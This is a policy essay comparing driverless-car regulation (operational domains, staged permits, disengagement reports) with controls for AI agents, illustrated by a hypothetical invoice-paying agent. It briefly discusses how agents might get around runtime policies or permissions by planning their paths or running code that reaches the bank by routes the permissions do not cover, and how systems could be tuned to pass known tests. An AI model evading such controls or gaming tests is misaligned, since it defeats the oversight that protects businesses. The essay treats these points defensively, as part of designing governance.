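Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that the company has about 70 remote assistants. Even if all 70 had been on duty and helping only those cars, each would have had about 12 to look after.

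Waymo says that more than 96% of the stops of two minutes or more ended with the car driving on by itself, and that some of those stops were ordinary traffic delays. The others caused more serious trouble. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

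A single dark junction was well within what Waymo had designed its cars to handle. But the fallback worked only while the queue for remote help was short, and the length of that queue depended on the whole fleet. An ODD that describes the surroundings of one car doesn't cover this. A ban on driving in power cuts would not have solved the problem by itself either, because Waymo would have had to act on it early in the afternoon, while its cars could still get out of the way.

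Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. This is fair for each car taken alone, but having the cars ask for confirmation and then wait was also a design choice, and it made every car depend on the same group of people. Waymo says it adopted the checks out of caution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

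The power cut also raised doubts about what counts as a safe stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the SAE standard needs a minimum requirement for a minimal risk condition. In his view, a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not is arguably Level 3, because it still needs a person to rescue it. California's definition of a minimal risk condition requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so a car stopped in the middle of a junction might qualify even if it blocks an ambulance.

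Waymo has since added an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This gives the software the condition it lacked. Waymo responded to the flood by keeping its cars out of more places, but after the power cut it let them cross dark junctions with fewer human checks. Whether that is safe depends on how often those checks had caught a mistake, which Waymo does not report in either of its accounts.

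The power cut came up again when Waymo applied to carry paying passengers in San Diego. The local transit agency protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions. But they rejected the protest as outside their review, because the DMV decides whether the cars are safe on the road. The DMV had approved the larger ODD a month before the power cut.

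### A domain for the invoice agent

The joinery workshop could write an operational domain for its invoice agent in the same form as a car's, with a range for each attribute, a way to detect when the agent has left the domain, and a fallback. The figures here are only illustrations.

| Attribute | Inside the domain | What detects an exit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payees | 40 suppliers on a list that only the bookkeeper can edit | The payment tool compares account numbers | Hold the payment and alert the bookkeeper |
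| Amounts | Up to $2,500 per invoice and $10,000 per week | The payment tool keeps a running total | Hold the payment and alert the bookkeeper |
| Accounts | One account, which the bookkeeper tops up each week | The bank checks the account and its balance | The bank refuses the payment |
| Tools | Read the inbox and order book, pay invoices, write to suppliers | Other systems reject the agent's login | The request fails and the log records it |
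| Hours | Weekdays from 9 to 5 | The payment tool checks the clock | Hold the payment until the next working day |
| Documents | Invoices in dollars that match an open order | The agent compares the invoice with the order | Hold the payment and alert the bookkeeper |

Most of these limits are more precise than anything in Waymo's ODD, and software outside the agent can enforce them. An account number either matches the list or does not, whereas somebody has to judge when snow has become "widespread". The exception is the last row, where the agent has to interpret a document. A fraudster would probably target that limit, for example by quoting a genuine order number on a forged invoice.

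### Does the method work for software?

The case for using operational domains with agents depends on three assumptions: someone can list the conditions in which the agent works, the system can detect when it has left them, and stopping is then safe. If all three are true, an evaluator can concentrate on testing the agent inside its domain and checking that it stops when it leaves.

Listing the conditions is in some ways easier than for a car, because a business already keeps records of suppliers, accounts and orders. But as the flood showed, danger can arise even when the listed conditions are met. Suppose a regular supplier sends a correct invoice for $1,800 during office hours but has delivered only half of the timber. The payment meets every condition in the table, but the workshop still should not make it. The bookkeeper could add proof of delivery to the table, as Waymo added flood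 risk to its restrictions, but perhaps only after the workshop had lost some money.

Amounts and account numbers are easy to check, but a condition such as "the supplier wrote this email" is much harder, because a message sent from a hijacked mailbox can look normal. The San Antonio car detected the danger and carried on, so the workshop should test the whole sequence from detection to fallback, for instance by sending the agent a fake invoice for $2,501 and checking that no money moves.

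Stopping is often safer for an agent than for a car, since a late payment to a timber merchant rarely hurts anyone, while a stopped car can block a road. But if an agent sends the money and halts before marking the invoice as paid, it may pay again when it restarts. It needs to finish or reverse the step first, much as a car should leave the traffic lane before it parks. For agents that defend computer networks, stopping may be the more dangerous choice, because the attack continues while they wait.

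There may also be too few people to handle the fallback, as happened in San Francisco. If an update made the agent hold every invoice, 200 might reach the bookkeeper on the last day of the month. The accounting-software firm might have a thousand customers in the same position, all calling its helpline. A domain should therefore state how many held payments the bookkeeper can handle in a day, and what the agent should do when there are more.

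### When a step depends on earlier steps

Most rows in the table check one action at a time, which is not always enough. If the agent pays invoice 1041 on Monday, paying it again on Tuesday is a mistake, even though the payee, amount, account and hour are all still within limits. The truck on the 25 mph street raised the same problem, because its position alone could not show whether it was breaking the rule.

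Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a general way to write such rules, which they call "policies on paths". A path is the sequence of steps that an agent has taken during a task. Before the agent takes another step, each policy gives that step a score from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that it would break the rule:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent and its registered details, P is the path so far, s\* is the proposed step, and Σ is a record shared by all of the organisation's agents. Ordinary permissions, such as whether an agent may send email, are a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of step. P would reveal a second payment within one task, but Tuesday's run is a new task with a new path, so a rule against paying twice needs Σ to show that somebody has already paid invoice 1041.

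Whether a message leaks information can also depend on the agent's earlier steps. The invoice agent is allowed to read the order book, which contains every supplier's prices, and to write to suppliers. If it reads one timber merchant's prices and then writes to a rival, it could reveal those prices. Removing either permission would prevent the leak but also stop the agent from doing its job. A path policy could instead let the agent write freely to a supplier until it has read another supplier's prices, and require the bookkeeper's approval after that.

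A separate program, the policy engine, combines the scores and then allows, pauses or blocks the step. It calculates the chance that the step breaks at least one rule:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If two policies score 0.2 and 0.3, v is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.44. If ten policies each score 0.1, v is about 0.65. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can together block a step that no single policy would block. The formula treats the policies as independent, so it counts a fact twice when two policies react to it.

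The checks need not be slow, because most useful policies give a yes or no answer and the engine can keep a short summary of the path, such as whether a person has approved anything yet, instead of rereading every step. But the engine must check each step before the agent takes it, and the agent must not be able to bypass the check. An engine that only reads the logs afterwards could report the second payment of invoice 1041 but not prevent it.

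The paper proposes a conceptual framework and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine of this kind. The scores currently indicate how serious a concern is, not a measured probability. The framework also assumes that agents do not plan their paths to avoid the rules, which the paper calls a fragile assumption. Someone must also think of each dangerous sequence in advance. A path policy would not catch the half-delivered timber unless its author had thought to require a delivery record.

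### Agents with no fixed domain

Many companies sell general-purpose agents on the promise that customers can ask them for almost anything. An operational domain for such a product might be so narrow that it defeats the product's purpose, or so wide that it excludes almost nothing. Cars already show the second problem. Waymo's California ODD excludes little within its mapped area besides snow and ice.

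One reply is that permissions can limit an agent's actions even when nobody can limit its tasks. Whatever the bookkeeper asks the agent to do, the payment tool can block any payment that goes to someone outside the 40 suppliers or brings the week's total above $10,000. This caps the direct loss, even on tasks that nobody foresaw. Businesses already do this with employees when they give an office manager a vague job description but tell the bank exactly how much the manager can sign for.

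This reply is convincing for payments but much less so for emails. If the bookkeeper asks the agent to help find new premises, an email accepting a ten-year lease uses the same permission as one asking for a copy of an invoice, and the lease could cost far more than the weekly payment limit. Agents that can write and run code may also be able to reach the bank or the mail server by a route that the permissions do not cover. Kaptein and colleagues recommend limiting code execution, or confining it to an isolated environment, when the risks are high.

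The workshop could also set permissions for each task. For the lease, the agent might be allowed to read documents and draft replies but not send them, and it would lose access to the bank account until it went back to paying invoices. Each task would then have a fixed domain, even though the product as a whole would not. The bookkeeper would have to choose the right limits every time or rely on the accounting-software firm for sensible defaults.

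## Permits granted in stages

An operational domain describes where a system may act, but someone must also decide when it may start. A regulator can give permission in stages, each with more freedom than the last. It can also let a company certify its own product, or exempt the company from a rule the product would break. US regulators have tried all three with driverless cars.

### California's steps

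A company that wants to run a driverless service in California must test its vehicles with a driver on board, then without one, before it can apply for deployment. The California DMV requires 50,000 test miles at each stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets conditions for the first stage, a testing permit that lasts two years. The company must already have tested its cars under controlled conditions that resemble, as closely as practicable, those in which the cars are meant to operate. It must show that it could pay $5 million in damages and tell the department which software version each test car runs. It may carry members of the public during testing but may not charge them.

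The required mileage depends on the vehicle. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires only 10,000 miles for vehicles with a top speed of 20 to 25 mph. A truck maker may count up to 400,000 miles driven in other states toward the 500,000 required at each stage if it supplies the reports that California would have required. According to the law firm Covington, a light vehicle must complete a total of 100,000 miles before it enters driverless commercial service. A heavy truck must complete 1,000,000, including 200,000 in California.

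These miles do not have to be free of crashes. The company must submit its collision reports from the previous year, along with records of hard braking and of driverless cars that got stuck in traffic lanes. The department decides how to weigh them.

It must also describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. California requires evidence of five kinds of safety. Functional safety covers dangers from failed parts, such as a dead sensor. Safety of the intended function covers dangers from an inadequate design even when every part works, as when Uber's software in Tempe discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. The other three are AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety.

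The description must also cover 14 elements, including remote assistance. For that element, the company must give the average and longest delays on the link to its cars. Stating the expected fleet size is optional, although the number of cars requesting help at once slowed Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut.

The department can ask outside experts to review the case. This goes well beyond the voluntary self-assessments that NHTSA has invited for nearly a decade. Covington notes that companies have tended to fill those with high-level narrative. NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them.

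The department grants a deployment permit if the testing satisfies it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define. The required mileage is therefore only a minimum, and the department must use its judgment. A company that is refused a permit can demand a hearing. Unlike a testing permit, a deployment permit has no end date.

Seven kinds of change need fresh approval:

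- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on snow
- a new vehicle model
- different days or hours of operation

For any of these changes, the company must update its safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks. Ordinary software updates are not on the list, so a company can rewrite how its cars handle junctions without applying again, though it must reapply to run them for an extra hour each night.

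Robotaxi companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which set up its own stages in 2018 and 2020. Its pilot programmes let companies carry passengers for free, with or without a driver in the car. Its deployment programmes let them charge fares, but companies must file a passenger safety plan to charge for driverless rides. A company can therefore hold the DMV's permit and still wait months to charge fares, as Waymo did in San Diego.

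Some opponents think even these rules are too permissive. The Teamsters union in California sued the DMV over them in August 2026 (Jenkins, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*).

### Texas and Arizona

A Texas law that took effect in May 2026 introduced the state's first permit for driverless cars. Operators need an authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department and a camera on board each vehicle, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The application relies mainly on the company's own statements, for instance that its cars can stop safely if the system fails, and the state sets no minimum mileage. Residents can file complaints online, and the department can restrict or withdraw the authorisation.

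Arizona issues no staged permits and requires no safety case. Its 2021 law lets a company run cars with nobody inside once it has sent the state a written statement and a plan for dealing with police. The statement must acknowledge that the cars comply with federal law, can obey traffic rules and can reach a minimal risk condition after a failure.

These lighter systems let companies start sooner and cost the state little to run. They also give officials less to examine before a car operates without a human driver, so most of the state's influence comes after a complaint or a crash. It would be hard to tell from crash rates which approach works better, because the same companies operate in several states. When Waymo finds a fault during testing in California, it also fixes that fault in its Phoenix cars.

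### Two federal routes: Zoox and Tesla

Under federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, which causes trouble when a vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals but a standard is written for vehicles that have them.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, makes a robotaxi with no manual controls. It first self-certified the vehicle, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Just Auto reports that Zoox then applied for an exemption in June 2025. NHTSA granted one for demonstrations and closed the investigation, but required Zoox to remove or cover its claims of compliance.

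In July 2026 Zoox became the first robotaxi company to receive an exemption for commercial use. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Reason, and runs for two years, until 31 July 2028, according to the Federal Register notice (2026). NHTSA waived parts of several standards, including those on wipers, rear visibility and brakes, on the legal ground that full compliance would prevent Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one.

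The exemption works partly as a staged permit. NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations" that can expand as the driving software matures. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, keep all its remote operators in the United States and sell no vehicles to the public. NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison said the agency can withdraw the exemption over major safety problems (Carrier Management, 2026). Zoox also needed state and local approval before it could charge for rides (ABC News, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026).

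Tesla took the other route and told NHTSA that its Cybercabs, which have no fixed steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met every applicable standard. On 3 September 2026 it put a small number of them into commercial service in Austin, Texas, and the agency opened an inquiry the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000. The agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its judgment that some standards did not apply to the car.

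One standard requires a driver to work the brakes "by means of a foot control". NHTSA is rewriting this and other rules, but the current ones stay in force until it finishes (Xinhua, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*, 2026). A week after opening the inquiry, the agency sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. Tesla answered by the extended deadline of 30 October. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found that the public version of Tesla's response was a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential.

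An exemption requires NHTSA's approval before the cars carry paying passengers, whereas self-certification lets the company put them in traffic before the agency has reviewed them. But the dispute over the Cybercab's certification is about equipment. NHTSA has no standard for whether a car stops for a school bus that is letting children off, so a car could have every required pedal and mirror and still drive past one.

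### Federal tests of driving competence

NHTSA has started work on driving tests for automated vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency will first ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" an automated vehicle needs, then design tests to measure them. It hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The effort follows incidents in which Waymo cars drove through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

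Companies would run the tests and certify the results themselves, so the tests have to be objective. Morrison wants a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. NHTSA describes the planned standards as the first for automated driving that could meet the Vehicle Safety Act's strict objectivity requirement.

A clear pass mark would be fair to companies because it would apply equally to all of them, but it would also tell them exactly what to prepare for. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and cut pollution only then. Even without cheating, engineers could tune driving software for the situations listed in the test and leave it weak in others, such as a flooded lane.

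### Drone permits and certificates

The proposed Part 108 would create two tiers of approval for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, replacing most of the FAA's individual waivers. A permit would cover smaller, lower-risk operations, such as parcel delivery with up to 100 active drones weighing no more than 110 pounds each. A certificate would cover larger fleets and riskier flights, and would require a training programme and a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards. The final rule may change these details.

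The FAA's two tiers are based on how much harm an operator could do, whereas California's stages are based mainly on experience. A small delivery firm could stay on a permit indefinitely without facing the heavier demands. The tiers also spare the FAA from studying the same kind of flight again for each new applicant.

### What a clean record can prove

California's 50,000 miles may sound like a lot, but it is weak evidence about crashes. Suppose a car has the same small chance, p, of crashing on every mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. Its chance of completing n miles without a crash is then

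(1 − p)ⁿ

The worst crash rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives, for large n,

p ≈ 3/n

A driverless car that has gone 50,000 miles without a crash could still have a crash rate as high as one per 16,700 miles. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of crash-free miles to get an approximate upper limit on the crash rate, at 95% confidence.

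| Record without a failure | Worst rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50,000 miles (one testing stage, light vehicle) | One per 16,700 miles |
| 100,000 miles (both stages, light vehicle) | One per 33,400 miles |
| 1,000,000 miles (both stages, heavy truck) | One per 334,000 miles |
| 1,000 agent tasks | One per 334 tasks |

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would need to cover about 1.6 million miles without a crash. Deaths are much rarer, at 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would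 take about twelve and a half years to do that.

Test miles can expose common faults, but evidence about deaths can come only from large fleets already in service, so no regulator could demand it before granting a permit. This is a good reason to widen permission gradually, since each stage limits how many people are at risk while the evidence builds up. It is also a reason to collect hard-braking reports, as California does, because near misses happen far more often than crashes and so let regulators identify an unsafe driving system sooner.

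The same arithmetic applies to agents. If an invoice agent gets 1,000 payments right in a row, its true error rate could still be as high as one in 334. At that rate, a workshop that pays 200 invoices a month might see seven wrong payments a year. But if the accounting-software firm has a thousand customers of that size, the agent handles 200,000 invoices a month and could get about 600 of them wrong.

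### Phased approval, as for medicines

The rule of three gives every mile equal weight, but 50,000 miles on a dry motorway reveal little about how a car will drive in a city in the rain. London and Danks, in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), base their case for phased approval on this problem. They consider a claim such as two million miles without an accident "relatively uninformative" unless the company also says where and in what conditions the car drove.

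London and Danks argue that a brake test works because engineers know what the brakes have to do and in which conditions. With older technology such as cruise control, the driver decides whether the conditions are suitable. An autonomous car has to assess the situation itself and choose how to behave. Nobody can list every situation beforehand, so London and Danks doubt that a fixed pass-or-fail test can cover that skill. If they are right, NHTSA's planned tests cannot be enough on their own.

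They see a closer match in medicine. A new drug also enters a complicated, changing environment before anyone fully understands when or why it works. Regulators deal with this by allowing wider use as evidence accumulates, and the two authors propose the same for cars:

1. **Early-phase testing** takes place in simulation and on closed tracks. Its purpose is to find the conditions in which the car starts to fail.
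2. **Transitional testing** moves to real roads under close monitoring, starting in ideal conditions. The developer plans which situations the car will meet, and makes them harder as it copes.
3. **Confirmatory testing** measures how reliable the car is in uncontrolled traffic, at first with trained engineers supervising.

Monitoring continues after approval, as it does for drugs. The regulator could demand all the developer's data, while keeping trade secrets confidential, and order changes to cars it has already approved.

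It would approve what London and Danks call an "ensemble", meaning the hardware and software together with the developer's assumptions about where and how the car will work. A truck that carries parcels between an airport and three depots is part of one ensemble, and an identical truck that delivers to any address in the city is part of another, which needs new evidence. California's rule on new areas follows the same logic.

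The comparison with drugs is imperfect, partly because people crossing the road, unlike patients in a trial, do not give consent. London and Danks accept this objection as legitimate, but reply that some learning has to happen in public and that a regulator able to stop the experiment is better than none. They also concede that approval would slow development, but think the delay is justified where failures kill people. They give less attention to the fact that a car's software, unlike a pill, may change every few weeks after approval.

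### Stages for the invoice agent

The joinery workshop might start by having the agent prepare payments and the bookkeeper make them. In the second stage, the agent would make each payment once the bookkeeper approved it. In the third, it would pay invoices under $500 without approval, and the bookkeeper would check every one afterwards. In the fourth, it would pay without approval up to its normal limit, with occasional checks.

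The agent's stages limit harm better than the stages for cars do. A test car endangers other people from its first mile on a public road, even with a driver inside. The agent moves no money in its first stage, so its mistakes waste only the bookkeeper's time.

A good record at one stage also may not predict what happens at the next. Suppose one invoice in 5,000 is a forgery. The chance that 1,000 ordinary invoices include no forgeries is about 82%, so the agent could finish a stage with a perfect score without being tested on the most important danger. London and Danks would test for forgeries deliberately instead of waiting for them to arrive. If the accounting-software firm slipped 300 forged invoices into the agent's inbox and the agent caught every one, it would probably miss fewer than one in 100 forgeries of those kinds. Fraudsters will invent other kinds, so the firm would need to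 keep adding new ones to the test.

The accounting-software firm should hold the permit, rather than the workshop. At 200 invoices a month, the workshop would need five months to reach 1,000, and it couldn't build a forgery test. The firm could gather 1,000 invoices across all its customers within a day. Similarly, Waymo applies for permits for its whole fleet, and its passengers don't have to apply. The firm's permit could cover invoice payment as a use, with limits that each workshop could tighten but not loosen.

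### Permission to release a model

The closest thing the US has to an AI permit covers models rather than particular uses, such as paying invoices. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary" framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off the market until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls this arrangement licensing in practice.

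If so, it lacks much of what makes California's system workable. A car company can read in advance what its application must contain, and if it is refused, it is told in writing and can demand a hearing. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the AI framework. A developer cannot easily prepare for criteria it has not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply them evenly. The June withdrawal does show that a government can stop a model within days if the developer hosts it, which is far faster than recalling a physical product.

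Some developers have set up their own stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases and a review before each step, from research to staff use and then to public release. The sequence resembles California's, except that OpenAI judges its own safety cases. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit could find that a company ignored its own procedures, but the company may release and replace several models between audits.

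These measures apply to the companies that build the largest models. Much less is known about smaller firms like the accounting-software firm. The first edition of the AI Agent Index, a public database that researchers compiled from documents and letters to developers, covered 67 agents. AI Frontiers reported in April 2025 that fewer than 20% of the developers disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported a safety evaluation by outsiders. Some may have tested their agents without publishing the results, but a workshop choosing between two invoice agents could not have known which had been tested. In California, an applicant for a permit has to show its evidence to an official.

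### When an update replaces what was tested

Frequent updates are the most serious problem for any staged permit. The calculation above assumes that the system stays the same throughout. If the AI company replaces the model four months into the workshop's five-month stage, the first 800 invoices are evidence only about the old system.

London and Danks propose that the regulator conduct a new review whenever any part of the ensemble changes. Applied strictly, this would keep an agent that is updated weekly in permanent testing and delay repairs. California takes the opposite approach and leaves ordinary updates to the company.

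Agents have an advantage here because old work is easy to repeat. The accounting-software firm can keep thousands of past invoices with the correct payment for each and test a new version on all of them overnight without moving any money. Car companies can replay situations in simulation, and California accepts simulation as evidence for an updated safety case, but it still requires the extra road miles. The method works better for the agent's payments than for its emails, because a supplier's old reply may not fit a question that the new version words differently. The firm could also give each update to 1% of its customers first and watch for problems that the repeated work missed.

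A workable rule might require a replay after every update, and a return to an earlier stage only after a major change. California's list for cars suggests some major changes, such as a higher payment limit or a new kind of task. A new underlying model should also count, even though the list has no equivalent, because it is more like changing the driver than servicing the car. The firm would also need a contract that bars the AI company from switching models without notice.

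### Who can afford a permit

Permits can also protect the companies that already have them. The magazine Reason makes this complaint about Zoox, whose exemption NHTSA intends to develop "as Zoox's technology advances". By the time other companies apply, the agency may have built its expectations around Zoox's design. London and Danks name regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, as a natural worry about their own proposal.

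The company that received the exemption was a challenger to Waymo, which leads the US market with cars that keep their steering wheels and need no such exemption. A common standard would still be fairer than separate exemptions for individual companies, and NHTSA expects its new rules to make many of those exemptions unnecessary.

The main cost of getting a permit in California is producing the evidence the state requires. The fee for a deployment application is $3,275, which is small compared with the cost of driving a truck for a million miles. A large company can spread that cost over thousands of vehicles, which a start-up cannot do. London and Danks argue that approval also protects careful companies, because one cheap and dangerous product can turn the public against the whole industry. That is a fair point, but this protection does not help a careful start-up that runs out of money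 during testing.

Setting lower requirements for lower-risk agents would help more. California requires less for slow vehicles, and the FAA has proposed requiring less for small fleets. An agent that can pay only 40 known suppliers, up to $10,000 a week, could likewise qualify with much less evidence than one with unrestricted access to a bank account.

A regulator could also share the cost of testing. London and Danks suggest that it might eventually design simulations and road tests for every developer to use. For invoice agents, it could build a shared library of genuine and forged invoices, so that small firms wouldn't need to build their own. The regulator would have to keep some of the forgeries secret, or developers would soon train their agents to recognise just those.

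## Disengagement reports: counting human takeovers

Starting in 2014, California required companies testing automated cars on its roads to count how often the drivers on board had to take control. In 2020 that count was still the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public, according to Claims Journal (2020). The California DMV abolished the requirement in 2026.

### What companies had to report

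The old rule was section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*. It required a company to report a "disengagement" when its car left autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. The company did not have to report a driver taking the wheel for other reasons, such as parking for lunch.

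Each annual report covered testing through 30 November. For every disengagement, the company gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and who initiated it (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger). It also listed the miles each car drove autonomously each month. In February 2021, the state suspended Kaizr's permit because the company had tested on public roads but filed no report, according to The Robot Report.

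The mileage gave the count a measure of exposure, so anyone could turn it into a rate:

miles per disengagement = autonomous test miles ÷ disengagements

### How the figures became a ranking

The press calculated disengagement rates every year. Insurance Journal's *Fewest Human Interventions for Waymo’s Autonomous Car Tests in California* (2018) named the leader in its headline. Automotive Fleet reported that in 2018 Waymo had the fewest disengagements per mile and Apple the most. The journalist Andrew Hawkins, in *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports*, listed eleven companies' results for 2019 but warned readers not to compare them. A press release from the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, listed companies' results for 2025 without that warning.

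| Year to 30 November | Company | Autonomous test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Waymo | 352,545 | 63 | 5,596 | Insurance Journal |
| 2017 | Cruise | 127,516 | 105 | 1,214 | The Robot Report |
| 2018 | Waymo | 1.26 million | about 110 | over 11,000 | Automotive Fleet |
| 2019 | Waymo | 1.45 million | about 110 | 13,219 | Hawkins |
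| 2019 | Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 | Hawkins |
| 2019 | Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 | Hawkins |
| 2019 | Lyft | 42,930 | 1,666 | 26 | Hawkins |
| 2025 | Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | Consumer Watchdog |
| 2025 | Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | Consumer Watchdog |
| 2025 | Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | Consumer Watchdog |

Nuro, which supplies driving technology for Uber's planned robotaxis, averaged 646 miles between human takeovers. Consumer Watchdog wrote in a headline that Nuro could not go 700 miles without human intervention, but if takeovers came at random, about a third of the stretches between them would have been longer than that.

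The DMV never endorsed the ranking. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), which announced the last set of reports, repeated that they were not designed for comparing companies. The companies complained too, though not consistently. In January 2020 Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief technology officer, called it a "myth" that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial service. A year later Cruise advertised an average of 28,520 miles per disengagement on its blog.

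### Why the figures could not be compared

Bryant Walker Smith told Hawkins that comparing companies by this measure was "worse than meaningless" because it created perverse incentives. He said a company could make itself look good by driving easy motorway miles in California and doing its real testing elsewhere.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose company A needs a takeover every 20,000 miles on motorways and every 2,000 miles in cities, while company B needs them twice as often on both. A drives 80,000 of its 100,000 miles in cities and has 41 takeovers, or one per 2,439 miles. B drives only 10,000 of its 100,000 miles in cities and has 19 takeovers, or one per 5,263 miles, so it looks more than twice as good as A despite being worse on both types of road. California's reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so outsiders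 could not correct for this.

Companies also decided for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety. Lyft's disengagement rate in 2019 was about 700 times Baidu's. The gap may have come partly from differences in skill and partly from differences in how they counted takeovers, but it is impossible to tell from the published figures how much each contributed. One commentary, *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, called disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams reported different things. A single fault could also be counted many times. Aurora, a developer of driving software, attributed a quarter of its 142 disengagements that year to one software issue.

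Baidu's first place would have been doubtful even if every company had counted disengagements the same way. Baidu had only six, so its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one per 8,300 miles to one per 49,000. Waymo's figure falls well inside that range.

The worst incentive was to tell drivers to wait a little longer before taking over. Usually the car would recover without a takeover, which would raise the company's score, but when it did not, the driver would have less time to prevent a crash. Drivers who were not watching the road, like Uber's in Tempe, would raise the score in the same way. The reports would not have revealed either problem.

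The reports left out simulation, driving on private roads or in other states, and cars in commercial service, so a successful company's figures covered less and less of what its cars did. They also left out driver-assistance systems below SAE Level 3, such as Tesla's Autopilot. A company that tested only such systems could hold a permit and report no autonomous miles, however often its drivers had to take over. Tesla had 32 cars registered for testing but reported only 12.2 autonomous miles for 2019, all from one demonstration run around its headquarters, with no disengagements. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a takeover every four miles.

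### The 2026 replacement

The DMV originally planned to expand the reports. Its 2024 draft would have extended them to cars in commercial service, as SFCTA (2024) noted. A California bill that year would have done the same, but the governor vetoed it over its timetable. The next draft, from April 2025, would have made the reports monthly, according to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load*. In December 2025, after industry comments, the department dropped the reports.

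California DMV replaced disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the final rulemaking documents. Companies that test with a driver must instead report each "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure" that leads the test driver to take over. The DMV defines such a failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

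Companies file reports monthly, and had 120 days after the rules took effect to prepare. For each failure, they give the date, time, cause and coordinates to four decimal places. Driverless test cars have no driver to take over, so companies report immobilizations for them instead. Companies must also report failures, immobilizations and mileage for cars in commercial service, which the old system did not cover.

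The industry argued that most disengagements are not failures. It said that careful test drivers take over early, sometimes for routine reasons, and that counting these takeovers against a company punishes caution. Aurora complained that the definitions were too broad and warned that the public would misread the results. Daimler's truck division wanted the state to rely on safety cases, crash reports and police notices. Waymo asked for an even narrower definition, limited to failures likely to end the trip immediately if nobody stepped in. The DMV did not include this limit in its final definition.

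The point about caution is good, and the new measure removes the reason to discourage early takeovers. The complaint about routine takeovers is weaker. The DMV now describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions", but the text of section 227.50 covered only failures and takeovers that safety required. If companies were reporting routine takeovers, such as stops for lunch, the department could have told them not to.

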